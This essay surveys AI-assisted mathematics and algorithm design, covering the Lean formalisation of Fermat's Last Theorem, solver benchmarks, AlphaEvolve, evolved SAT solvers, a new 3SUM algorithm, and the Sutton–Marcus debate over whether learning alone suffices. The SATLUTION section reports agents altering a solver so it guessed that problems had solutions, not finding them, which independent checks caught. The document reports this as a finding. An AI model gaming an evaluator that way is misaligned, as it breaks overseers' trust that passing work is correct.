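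For the Riemann hypothesis itself, the evidence favours Marcus a little. Claude failed to prove it in August, when Sumner gave it only encouragement. OpenAI's agents tried it in September along with the other Millennium problems, and the company reported no solution before it moved them to Navier–Stokes. Neither attempt is a fair test of what a model could have done alone in November, because the August run used an earlier model and few tokens, the September agents stopped work on this problem early, and neither run could use the results that appeared in October. But the attempts do show that simply asking for a proof was not enough at the time.

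Lean's role in discovery is less clear than its role in checking. In August and September the agents had their arguments before the Lean versions existed, whereas AlphaProof needed Lean for every step. But Anthropic says that writing Lean seems to help Claude find new proofs. In many recent projects Claude formalised a result while still working on it, and it appeared to use the unfinished Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. If Claude worked this way on the Riemann hypothesis, Lean helped it find the proof as well as check it.

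### Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem

The strongest evidence about mathlib comes from a project that produced no new theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. Wiles published his proof in 1995, but a proof for human readers skips obvious steps and relies on a large body of published work. Lean needs every step, and somebody first has to formalise whatever the argument relies on. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to do this in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

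Claude finished in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. Its proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as mathlib, and contains 29,511 theorems. Anthropic describes the model as a general-purpose research version roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and says it used about six billion output tokens in total. That is nearly 200 times as many as Claude used on the zeta zeros, but less than a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

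People supplied almost no mathematics during the run. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes encouraged the agents or suggested priorities. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they allowed one to three more weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they proved the last part that evening.

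The software around the model made a large difference. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher behind it, moved it to Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to those its proof needs, so an agent can see what to try next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up Lean, and gives each statement a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse it. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any attempt to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The failed attempts contributed only about 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated lines.

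The comparison is not a clean ablation, because the later runs could also build on the earlier work. It still suggests that expertise entered the project through the harness. Peng gave almost no mathematical direction, but he knew how to organise a large formalisation, and his group had put that knowledge into code.

The Fermat project gives mixed evidence for Marcus's point about mathlib, the community's library. Claude relied on mathlib, adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one, and followed a published route through Wiles's argument. But in less than two weeks it wrote five times as much formal mathematics as mathlib contains. Alpöge's Riemann code, which builds directly only on mathlib, is about eight times mathlib's size. Mathlib gave both projects a foundation and trustworthy definitions, but the models wrote most of the formal mathematics the proofs needed.

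The lack of a large formal library may therefore be less of an obstacle than Marcus suggests, provided that the field has a formal language and a checker, because models could write much of the library. This doesn't help with medicine or business, where no program can certify that an answer is right. Marcus's doubts about those fields don't depend on how much of mathlib people wrote.

### Comparison runs that are missing

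Most of the uncertainty in these cases comes from experiments that nobody has published. One such experiment would give the same model the same problem and the same number of tokens, with and without Lean. It would need to measure separately how often the model finds a correct proof and how often it can tell a correct proof from a faulty one, because Lean might greatly improve the second while barely affecting the first.

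Even that experiment would understate Lean's contribution if the model had learned from Lean during training, as the olympiad models of 2025 may have done. To measure this effect, a company would have to train two models, one with Lean proofs and rewards and one without. Training two models with Lean, only one of which had access to mathlib, would show how much work the library saves.

The effect of expert guidance also needs a direct test. Anthropic could give the model that Alpöge used to somebody like Sumner, with the same tools and budget and only the papers that existed on 6 October. A single failure would be weak evidence, because a single success may also have involved luck. Alpöge's project, the zeta-zero bound and the Navier–Stokes proof are each one success, and without repeated runs no one can tell how often the same setup would work.

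For Navier–Stokes, the most useful runs would separate the effect of the new model from that of the huge budget. GPT-6 Astra could work on the problem with 130 billion tokens, and the new model could work on it with a hundredth of that. Another run could keep the new model and the full budget but stop staff from moving agents or passing on insights. Blocking access to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers would only partly test how much earlier mathematics contributed, because the model may have read the papers in training.

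Runs of that size cost millions of dollars each, but many smaller ones are affordable. At $50 per million tokens, a company could repeat Claude's work on the zeta zeros 100 times for about $155,000, half with Lean and half without. OpenAI could run an even better experiment on the roughly 3,600 problems that its model failed to solve in October. It could rerun one random sample with ten times the compute, another with Lean at every step and a third with an expert's hints, then count how many problems the model solves in each. OpenAI has published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results it released.

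## Algorithm design: progress by hand and by language models

Research mathematics has no comparison group to show how far programs would have got without machine learning. The closest substitute is the neighbouring field of algorithm design. Between the late 1980s and 2020, programs that solve hard logic and planning problems became thousands of times faster, and people wrote nearly all the improvements by hand. Language models have contributed since 2023, first by proposing short functions and later by rewriting whole programs.

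### How the solvers reason

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all becomes impractical as n grows.

Suppose a host is deciding which of five friends, A to E, to invite, under four conditions:

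1. If A and C come, D must come.
2. If C and D come, E must come.
3. A, D and E must not all come.
4. B or C must come.

A solver guesses a value, works out what follows, and guesses again. Suppose it guesses that A, B and C all come. Condition 1 then forces D to come and condition 2 forces E, which breaks condition 3. A solver of the early 1990s would undo its last guess. A modern one first traces the contradiction to the guesses about A and C, since B played no part, and adds a fifth condition, that A and C must not both come. It then goes back to the point where it had guessed only that A comes. The new condition rules out C, condition 4 requires B, and leaving out D and E satisfies everything else.

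This saves little work here. But if the solver had guessed values for 20 unrelated variables between A and C, it might have reached the same contradiction for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of those values.

The conditions are called clauses, and this step is called clause learning, but it is not machine learning. The solver deduces the new clause from the old ones, so it needs no examples and adjusts no weights, and it keeps nothing for the next problem.

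Integer-programming solvers work in a similar way. The goal in a linear program (LP) is to find the best value of some quantity, such as profit, under limits like 2x + 2y ≤ 3. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. The solver first ignores that requirement. If x must be whole but comes out as 1.5, it splits the problem into one part with x ≤ 1 and another with x ≥ 2. It drops any part that cannot beat a whole-number answer it already has, much as alpha-beta search drops chess moves. It also adds limits called cuts, which remove fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones. For example, if x and y are whole numbers, 2x + 2y is even, so 2x + 2y ≤ 3 implies x + y ≤ 1.

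### Old solvers on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old solvers on a new computer, a 2019 Xeon, and new solvers on an old one, a 1999 Pentium III. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The results are now dated, but few fields have such a direct test.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
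|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers averaged 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Old solvers on the old computer averaged 53, and new solvers on the new computer averaged 191. By the Shapley rule, better solvers account for 76 of the extra 138 problems and better hardware for 62. If we instead count every problem that at least one solver in a group finished, the new solvers on the old computer and the old solvers on the new one both finished 124.

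The problems had to be small enough for the old computer, so the test leaves out the very large ones that people now solve. Some of the solvers' progress also depends on modern chips. MapleSat19 solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect this is partly because it is heavily tuned for modern hardware.

They also ran solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented several generations of methods in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, his solver without clause learning finished 4 problems and his solver with it finished 98. The solver with clause learning finished 31 even on the 1999 computer. Simplifying the problems beforehand also mattered, raising the score of the solver without clause learning from 4 to 45 on the 2019 computer.

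### Integer programming from 2001 to 2020, and since

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020 on the same computer. Better algorithms made solving linear programs (LP) about 9 times faster and mixed-integer linear programs (MILP) about 50 times faster. Hardware also became about 20 times faster, so the total speedup was roughly 180-fold for LP and 1,000-fold for MILP.

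Those averages cover only the problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. On a standard set of 240 MILP problems, the old solvers failed on 149 that the new ones solved, typically in under two minutes. Counting each failure as a full day would raise the speed-up on that set to a factor of 335, and harsher penalties would raise it to 8,125, so Koch and colleagues report the failures separately. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a computer 12 times faster would have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit. Better algorithms made most of the intractable problems solvable.

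Koch and colleagues could not determine how much of the algorithmic gain came from each idea, because companies keep some of their methods secret and because the methods interact, as AlphaFold's parts do.

Earlier progress was faster still. Gurobi (2017), a company that sells solvers, gives the example of a production-planning problem that took 29.8 days with 1988 software and 59.1 seconds with 2003 software on the same machine. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, MILP solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with hardware held fixed. That rate is similar to the 16-month figure for image recognition, although the two are not strictly comparable. Because the solvers were written by hand, rapid progress is not in itself evidence of machine learning.

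The 50-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured over about 20 years is a doubling only every three and a half years. Their average leaves out the problems with the largest gains, which explains part of the difference. Not all algorithms improve this quickly. Ho and colleagues cite a survey in which 30–43% of algorithms improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size.

*Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a talk updated in March 2026, gives more recent figures. It compares solvers with one another and does not divide their progress between hardware and algorithms. Solvers now use graphics chips, which no leading solver did in 2020. On 65 large linear programs, the solver COPT typically took 25 seconds on an ordinary processor, 21 on a graphics chip and 15 on a newer one.

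Mittelmann also worries that developers now use machine learning to tune solvers to his tests. In autumn 2025 OptVerse, which he calls "the AI code", typically took 117 seconds on the 240 MILP problems, against 133 for COPT. He then reshuffled the rows and columns of each problem, which does not change the mathematics, and reran the test. OptVerse took 173 seconds and COPT 101. A change of software version may explain some of this, but one would expect the reversal if OptVerse had been tuned to the earlier ordering.

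### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write short functions that helped to solve an open mathematical problem. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its successor, AlphaEvolve, as able to develop entire programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the loop:

1. A person writes the instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a program and scores the result.
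2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The best programs go into the database, with some variety preserved so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. The loop then returns to step 2.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the model's weights never change during the search loop. The model learned to write code beforehand, and the rest is run-time search with a hand-built evaluator. AlphaEvolve uses a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ones.

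AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, of 54 matrix sizes tested, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. The 48-multiplication method is a fixed list of sums and products, so a computer can run it without a neural network.

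The evolved program is often itself a search procedure. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this saves computation, because the language model, which takes a lot of computing power, designs a search strategy once, and an ordinary computer then runs it many times using little. Google also uses evolved code in its own operations. Google Cloud says that a better scheduling method recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average, and that a faster piece of low-level code cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

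AlphaEvolve can also improve one step of a human method. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω for very large n, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to help design a better optimiser for an existing method, and lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.371177. Less than two months later, an OpenAI preprint from October, cited in *Smallest Multiplicative Stretch for an α-APASP* (2026), gave a bound of 9/4, or 2.25.

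### What happens when parts of the loop are missing

Open copies of AlphaEvolve let outside researchers run the system with parts removed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tests one such copy on packing problems with two choices of language model. The score in the circle problems is the sum of the circles' radii, where higher is better, and the score in the hexagon problem is the size of the container, where lower is better.

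| Problem | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve, Qwen3-Coder-30B | CodeEvolve, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63597 |
| 32 circles in a square | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 2.93950 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | 2.36583 | 2.36339 | 2.36583 |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon | 3.93009 | 4.02786 | 3.93794 |

Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, did as well as Gemini on the first two problems but worse on the other two, so a stronger model helps on only some problems.

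The evolutionary search mattered too. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score. With 26, a naive baseline could match the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Versions that showed the model other successful programs could beat AlphaEvolve, while versions that showed it only a program's own ancestors could not.

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested another kind of context by letting the model search the scientific literature before proposing changes. On a circle-packing task, the loop raised the score from 0.389 to 2.735 without the literature and to 2.981 with it. In predicting the properties of molecules, it raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 without the literature and to 0.815 with it. The model's existing knowledge was therefore enough for about nine-tenths of the gain on the first task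 but only a quarter on the second. These are single comparisons on two tasks, and the gain on molecules is small enough that chance could have affected it.

### Agents that rewrote a SAT solver

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to whole SAT solvers, with tens of thousands of lines of code. Its system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. One Claude model planned each change and another wrote the code. The evaluator then ran the new solver on 400 problems from the 2024 contest, using 800 processor nodes for about an hour. AutoModSAT, described in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), also uses language models to improve a solver.

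After 70 rounds, Yu and colleagues tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 contest's problems, which had not been used in the evolution. The best one solved 347, about 4% more than the human-designed winner, which solved 334 on the same hardware. Both the winner and the five starting solvers already contained decades of human ideas.

The researchers also wrote the evaluator and a set of rules about SAT solving, testing and safe programming. In a trial of 20 rounds without the rules, 7 rounds failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. Some of the agents' changes made the solver guess that a problem had a solution instead of finding one. Independent checks caught such errors. They tested whether a claimed solution satisfied every clause, and they required a proof for any claim that no solution existed.

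The evaluator's scoring influenced what the agents improved. When the score counted only solved problems, the agents concentrated on unsolved ones. After the researchers added a score that also rewarded speed, the agents turned to problems that already had a solution.

Yu and colleagues did not test the evolved ideas separately, because the agents had added more than 10,000 lines of closely connected code. Some of those ideas involve a little learning. The solver tries different strategies as it runs and favours those that have worked well, a technique that some human-written solvers already used. Most of the program is conventional code, and it runs without a language model.

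### A faster algorithm for 3SUM

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and researchers had improved on it only slightly in decades of work. Many came to assume that no method could reduce the exponent, and used that assumption as evidence that other problems were hard too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. An internal Claude model discovered it while working on a problem in cryptography. The session had no human input and used 16 million output tokens, about half as many as Claude's work on the zeta zeros. Claude later checked the main results in Lean.

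Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into the problem of finding selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Fast multiplication methods do unnecessary work here because they compute every entry. Claude's algorithm starts from a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity found by Arnold Schönhage. It skips every branch of the recursion that doesn't contribute to a selected entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other identities and failed. They simplified and strengthened Claude's version, and used known links between problems to find faster algorithms for many other problems.

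The improvement has no practical use yet. Even if each step took the same time as in the textbook method, the new algorithm would be twice as fast only for a list whose length is a 377-digit number, and it also has enormous fixed overhead. The improvement matters because it disproves the assumption.

*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (17 November 2026), gives a different algorithm that also beats n². The paper extends the approach to sums of k numbers for every odd k, whereas Alman and Vassilevska Williams had covered only k = 3. Neither 3SUM algorithm contains machine learning. Claude needed machine learning to discover the first, but a programmer could implement it from the published description, as with Strassen's method of 1969.

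## The dispute over whether learning alone is enough

Since 2019, some researchers have argued that general methods and more compute will keep replacing hand-built parts, while others have argued that AI will always need them. Both sides often cite the same systems. Richard Sutton treats computer Go as a victory for general methods, while Gary Marcus calls AlphaGo a hybrid. Both sides can also cite a result like Claude's 3SUM algorithm as support.

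### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually work best, by a large margin. Available compute hardly changes during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a system is to add expert knowledge. Over a longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it keep improving, while built-in knowledge stops helping and can even hinder progress.

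Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, so his essay does not defend learning alone. His first example is the 1997 chess match, which Deep Blue won by deep search with little help from learning. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in *Nature* in November 2025, attributes the chess win to programs "simply fed lots of game data", which leaves out the search. Deep Blue is also an awkward example for Sutton because experts had put a great deal of chess knowledge into its evaluation formula.

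Sutton's other examples are closer to pure learning. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In image recognition, networks replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT, and kept only convolution and a few similar assumptions. Sutton would like designers to stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and to build in only methods that can discover them.

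Some later events fit this well. Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written evaluation function and kept the search. AlphaFold is a mixed case, since its designers later dropped much of the built-in geometry but kept the sequence alignments.

Sutton's essay is hard to refute because its claim is about the long run. Whenever systems with hand-built knowledge are ahead, he can reply that compute has not grown enough yet. A fair test would set the period in advance. If the compute available for some problem grew a thousandfold and the systems with built-in expertise still led, that would count against his claim. SAT and integer-programming solvers come close to being a counterexample, because human ideas contributed more than half of their improvement over two decades in which computers became much faster. But most of those ideas were better ways to search, so Sutton could say they support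 his claim too.

### Brooks on where the human work went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that these systems still rely on human ingenuity, but that it has moved into the design of networks, training procedures and datasets. For example, people designed convolution, and they choose the network for each new problem.

Brooks gives the example of a network trained for autonomous driving that read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. No person would do this, he says, because stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white. The network had not learned to work out an object's real colour from pixel values, which vary with the light. More labelled pictures might fix the problem, but people would then be putting their knowledge into the labels, and Brooks considers that just as much a way of building knowledge in.

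Brooks is right that the human work moved. Three people looked at each ImageNet picture, and somebody has to write AlphaEvolve's evaluator. But moving the work can also reduce it. An expert who improves a chess formula helps only chess, whereas AlphaZero's designers used almost the same program for three games. Brooks's argument depends on how much new expert work each additional task requires. If that amount kept falling towards zero, his objection would lose most of its force, even though people had designed the original system. OpenAI's report of "very little IMO-specific work" behind its 2025 olympiad model is a small piece of evidence that the amount is falling.

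Brooks thought that making a network learn what convolution provides would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Researchers have since tested this fairly directly with vision transformers, which have much less of that structure built in. The one that Karpathy shrank to a 1989 compute budget did worse than a convolutional network, but large ones do very well. Convolution helped most when compute was scarce, which is the pattern Sutton describes.

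Brooks also wanted to count the total cost. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty, and that only very large companies could afford to train many networks. He called this unsustainable. But by Epoch AI's estimates, training compute kept growing fast, mostly because companies spent more, not because chips got cheaper. Brooks was right about the expense but underestimated how much companies would pay. Scale did win, as Sutton predicted, but the falling price of compute, which he gave as the reason, explains only a small part of the growth.

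### The Rubik's-cube hand

In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube, and the two camps argued about what had solved it. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe three parts:

1. A learned vision network estimates the position of the cube. Either the same network or sensors inside a modified cube measure how far each face has turned.
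2. Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional solving program, works out the list of moves.
3. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, moves the fingers to carry out each move.

The paper states that sensing and control were the hard problem and that finding the moves was easy. OpenAI's announcement also named Kociemba's algorithm. Marcus nevertheless called the announcement misleading, The Next Web reported, and *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* describes his point that Kociemba's algorithm, not deep learning, had computed the solution. The Next Web replied that making a hand that doesn't drop things is far harder than making a cube solver. Others said that the robot could have learned to find the solution with more training.

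Akkaya and colleagues trained their network on many simulations with different physical properties to prepare it for the real world. In one version people chose the range of variation, while in the others an automatic procedure widened the range as the network improved. They then ran ten trials of each version on the real robot.

| Choice of simulations | Training time | Tracking of the faces | Average successful moves | Half scramble | Full scramble |
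|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic | 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic | Months, at larger scale | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic | Months, at larger scale | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

A full scramble takes 43 moves, counting both turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. With equal compute, the automatic procedure raised the average number of moves completed by two. Much longer training raised it by another 23, and replacing the sensors with cameras lowered it by 14. Each average comes from only ten trials, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

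Kociemba's algorithm played no part in these figures. Each trial began with a solved cube, and the hand had to follow a fixed list of scrambling moves. The researchers treated this as equivalent to solving, because scrambling a solved cube takes the same moves in reverse. The success rates therefore measure only how well the hand manipulated the cube, so Marcus's objection applies to the videos and the headline claim that the robot "solved" the cube, but not to these rates.

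Learning alone was not enough to solve a scrambled cube, because Kociemba's algorithm worked out the moves. But for turning the faces as instructed, learning handled nearly everything that no one had managed to program by hand, with some help from the sensors. Replacing the algorithm with a trained network would be an easy way to test whether learning could have done the rest. Success would show that learning can be enough, but it would give engineers no reason to give up a solver that already works.

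### Marcus's case for hybrids

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) lists ten weaknesses of the method, including its need for huge amounts of data, its inability to tell causes from correlations, and how easily people can fool it. He traces many of them to the fact that networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples and badly on less similar ones.

Marcus's simplest evidence comes from 1997, when he trained small networks to return any binary number he gave them, but showed them only even numbers. They handled some new even numbers correctly, but for 15 they returned 14. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A programmer's rule, f(x) = x, works for every number because x is a variable that can stand for any number. Marcus calls such operations on variables symbol manipulation, and wants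 AI to combine them with learning.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus adds that people have already written down much of the world's knowledge in symbols, and that symbolic programs are more reliable at arithmetic and easier to verify. He points to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1.

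Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher interviewed by Scientific American, offers a more exact measurement. Her system answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. If the network only recognises the objects and a symbolic program works out the relations, the system needs just a tenth as many examples, and with a hundredth it still reaches 92%. This is good evidence that hybrids can work with less data. That matters most in fields like robotics, where examples are expensive, and much less where a computer can generate them.

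In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) give the current version of the argument that learning alone is not enough. They think that combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is probably necessary for reliable AI, but not sufficient. Their main examples of success are DeepMind's olympiad systems, and they also say AlphaFold is similar in spirit because it has geometry built in. Their evidence that language models use tools unreliably is weaker, because it comes from 2023 tests.

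A network that reasoned reliably about unfamiliar problems, with no symbolic part while it ran, would be evidence against the view that such reasoning needs one. OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model comes close, since it worked without tools. Marcus could answer that the model may have learned to manipulate symbols. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he had already distinguished networks that manipulate symbols from those that don't. In 2022, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning suggested that networks could learn to manipulate symbols from data. Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", because how a system came about is separate from how it works.

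The distinction is reasonable, but it can make the thesis impossible to refute. If any network that reasons well must have learned to use symbols, no network's success can count against Marcus. To test the thesis, researchers would have to look inside the network for operations that work the same way on any value, as f(x) = x does. They could also change the names and numbers in a problem and see whether the network still solves it.

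### Whether Claude Code is a hybrid

At the end of March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that a file for internal debugging had gone out with a routine update. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to one component of 3,167 lines, mostly nested if-then rules with 486 branch points. He concludes that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

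Whether Claude Code is neurosymbolic depends on the definition. Belle and Marcus include language models that use code interpreters, but admit in a footnote that people debate whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, use the term only when symbolic structures with well-defined meanings take part directly in learning or inference. Their definition clearly includes AlphaGeometry's deduction engine and excludes code that only formats a model's answer for the screen. A program that an agent writes, runs and learns something from is harder to classify. On the loosest definition, every chatbot is a hybrid, because ordinary code passes text to the model and picks each token from its probabilities. The claim that the future is neurosymbolic could not turn out false under that definition.

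Experiments can test why Claude Code is better. Some programmers reply to Marcus that the command line and the Python interpreter are old, and that only the models have improved. The harness experiments mostly support them. Newer models did far better in the bare mini-SWE-agent harness, and Claude Opus 5 gained nothing from Claude Code's extra software. If Anthropic's hand-written rules mainly explained the agent's ability, the model should have done much worse without them.

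But mini-SWE-agent also lets the model run commands and tests. Without such tools, a model could write code but not check whether it worked. Marcus is therefore right that coding agents depend on symbolic tools, as he is about Lean and the Riemann proof, but he is probably wrong about what made the agents better.

In a post on X that traeai reproduces, Marcus calls Claude Code, code interpreters and tool use exactly what he had argued for in 2018 and 2022. Critics accuse him of weakening his claim, saying he first argued that language models were the wrong approach and now argues that they need an interpreter. That is unfair to his 2018 paper, in which he wrote that nobody needed to abandon deep learning and compared it to a power screwdriver that belongs with other tools. But he did not foresee in that paper how simple it would be to combine deep learning with symbolic operations. Most of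 the paper's examples build those operations into the network itself, whereas in a coding agent, a model trained largely on text writes an ordinary program and an ordinary computer runs it.

### Chollet on skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, thinks both camps pay too much attention to skill. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. By this definition, a person who learned to play Go fairly well in a hundred games might show more intelligence than AlphaGo Zero, which needed millions.

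His test, now called ARC-AGI, is a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers are of little use.

In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the test, and 87.5% with about 172 times the compute. Earlier language models had done badly, so this was strong evidence that a learned system could adapt to new rules. It was weaker evidence of efficiency, because OpenAI had trained the model on many of the public puzzles and the last 12 points took so much more compute. Leading entries in the public contests of 2024 and 2025 used much smaller models and kept training them on each puzzle's examples. Chollet's group has since made the test harder, first with more complex puzzles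 and then with small games whose rules the player has to discover.

A high score alone cannot settle Chollet's question, since developers can increase a system's skill with practice puzzles or compute. A system would meet his standard if it learned unfamiliar games in as few attempts as a person does, without special preparation. His standard would matter less in practice if models could do nearly all the work people want while still learning inefficiently.

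### Sutton's criticism of language models

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of ever-larger language models, but Sutton is sceptical of them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models imitate what people write, have no real goal, and do not learn from the consequences of what they do. In his view, training on human text is another way to put human knowledge into a machine, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake models trained this way. He also told *Nature* two months later that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element, as Marcus proposes, is "probably a mistake".

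Patel replied that imitation and experience work together, because human text gives a model the starting point it needs to learn from experience. DeepSeek-R1-Zero supports this, since its trial-and-reward stage depended on pretraining on text. Sutton can cite AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human games, but few subjects give an untrained model feedback as useful as Go does.

His complaint about learning after release is harder to answer. Developers normally fix a model's weights before people use it, so anything it learns in a conversation lasts only as long as the text stays in its input. AlphaProof keeps training on variants of a hard problem, which shows that fixing the weights is a choice and not a limit of neural networks.

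Mathematical results from 2026 are evidence against any strong version of Sutton's view, because models that began by imitating human text proved theorems that no person had proved. A system that learned from experience alone and outperformed these models would support his view, but none has come close in mathematics or programming.

### Which predictions held

Several of these people, and some of their opponents, made forecasts that one can now check.

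| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will read medical scans better than radiologists within five years | No radiologist had lost their job to it by 2022, according to Marcus |
| Chollet, 2017: returns in vision and speech are diminishing | Largely right for ImageNet, where the error was already close to its floor |
| Marcus, 2018: deep learning may be approaching a wall | Wrong about the timing |
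| Marcus, 2018: developers will need to supplement deep learning with symbolic tools | Right for coding agents and formal proof |
| Brooks, 2019: the growth in training costs is unsustainable | Costs grew as he feared, and companies paid them |
| Marcus, 2022: scaling may be close to its limits | Mostly wrong, though the fastest gains came after developers added reasoning training |
| Marcus, 2024: generative AI "will soon flame out" | Wrong so far |

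Marcus is slightly unfair to Hinton. Hinton forecast how well networks would read scans, but he also advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, and it is mainly the advice that looks bad. Radiologists do more than classify pictures, and hospitals do not replace them as soon as a program outperforms them on a test.

The 2018 paper contains a clearer mistake. Marcus wrote that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots now answer them easily. He had assumed that no training set could cover questions so varied, but text from the whole internet covered them well enough. He also proposed four broader challenges. Models have gone far beyond one, answering school science questions. Their success in mathematics and programming doesn't show whether they can meet another, which calls for a robot that can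 put up a tent or assemble IKEA shelves from instructions.

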